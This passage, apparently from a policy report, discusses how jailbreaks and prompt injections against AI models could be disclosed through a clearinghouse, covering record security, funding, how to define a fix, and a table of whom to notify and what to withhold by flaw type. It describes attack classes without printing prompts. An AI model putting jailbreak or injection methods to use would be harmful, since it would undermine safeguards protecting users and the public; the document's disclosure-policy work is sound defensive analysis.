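A store of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be a prime target for spies and criminals. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by keeping no central copy of reports, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks and tracks them until they are fixed needs to keep some records. It could reduce the danger by deleting harmful outputs after grading and storing prompts on machines with no network connection. The proposal that it also host shared datasets for training classifiers would increase the danger, because many people at many companies would need access.

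Funding is another weak point, because if developers pay for the bounties, the largest developer could threaten to leave after several bad grades. A levy fixed several years in advance, or partial government funding, would weaken this threat.

Nobody can force developers to join a clearinghouse, either, and those most likely to join are the ones that already respond to reports. A clearinghouse could still accept reports about a company that refused to take part, notify the company and publish the date of notification, just as CERT/CC records that a maker has given no statement. This would be awkward for the company, but the 2025 notice suggests that several large developers can tolerate it.

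The proposed embargo would allow "reasonable time to fix", but people disagree about what counts as a fix for a jailbreak. The clearinghouse would have to define a fix, for example as a success rate below 1% on a fixed number of new rewordings of the jailbreak, and run the test itself. Without a definition, it would move towards 0DIN's position, in which the embargo ends when the organisation feels that it should.

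Starting with the whole plan would be a mistake because shared grading and joint bounties need agreement among competitors, which could take years. CERT/CC already notifies several makers at once, arranges publication dates and has staff who work on AI. It could start publishing how long the jailbreaks it handles take to fix, with far less setup than the whole plan needs. It has no budget for rewards and would need outside experts to judge weapons-related answers, but finders who don't want payment could use it now.

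### Choices by kind of flaw

The following table applies these arguments to common cases. The rows on coding bugs and on attacks already under way follow settled practice. The rest are recommendations, which assume that the finder hasn't signed an agreement forbidding them.

| Kind of flaw | Whom to tell | What to publish, and when | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding bug in an AI tool | The maker; CERT/CC if the maker doesn't respond | An advisory after 30 to 90 days, with or without a fix | Full technical details, until about 30 days after a patch |
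| Prompt injection against one application | The application's maker and the model's developer | An advisory within 120 days | The exact hidden text, until users have the fix |
| Prompt injection that works on several assistants, such as the calendar flaw | Every affected maker on the same day, and CERT/CC | An advisory on a common date, counted from the last notification | The exact hidden text, until most makers have responded |
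| Harmful behaviour that needs no attacker, such as wrong medicine doses | The developer and companies that use the model for that purpose | A full account within weeks, because users can protect themselves | Personal data |
| Jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new | The developer | The method after a fixed period | The prompt, until someone has tried it on more dangerous subjects |
| Jailbreak that gives real help with hacking | The developer, affected rivals and CERT/CC | Existence and severity on a fixed date; the general method after a fix | Exact prompts and working attack code |
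| Jailbreak that gives real help with weapons of mass destruction | The developer, affected rivals and a government testing institute | Existence, dates and the developer's response on a fixed date | Method, prompts and outputs, with no end date |
| Jailbreak that works only on an open-weight model | The developer and the main companies that host the model | Existence and general method after a short delay | Dangerous outputs; the prompt too, if it might carry over to closed models |
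| Any flaw that attackers are already using | Everyone who can block it, on the same day | Whatever helps users protect themselves, within seven days | Details that would help only more attackers |
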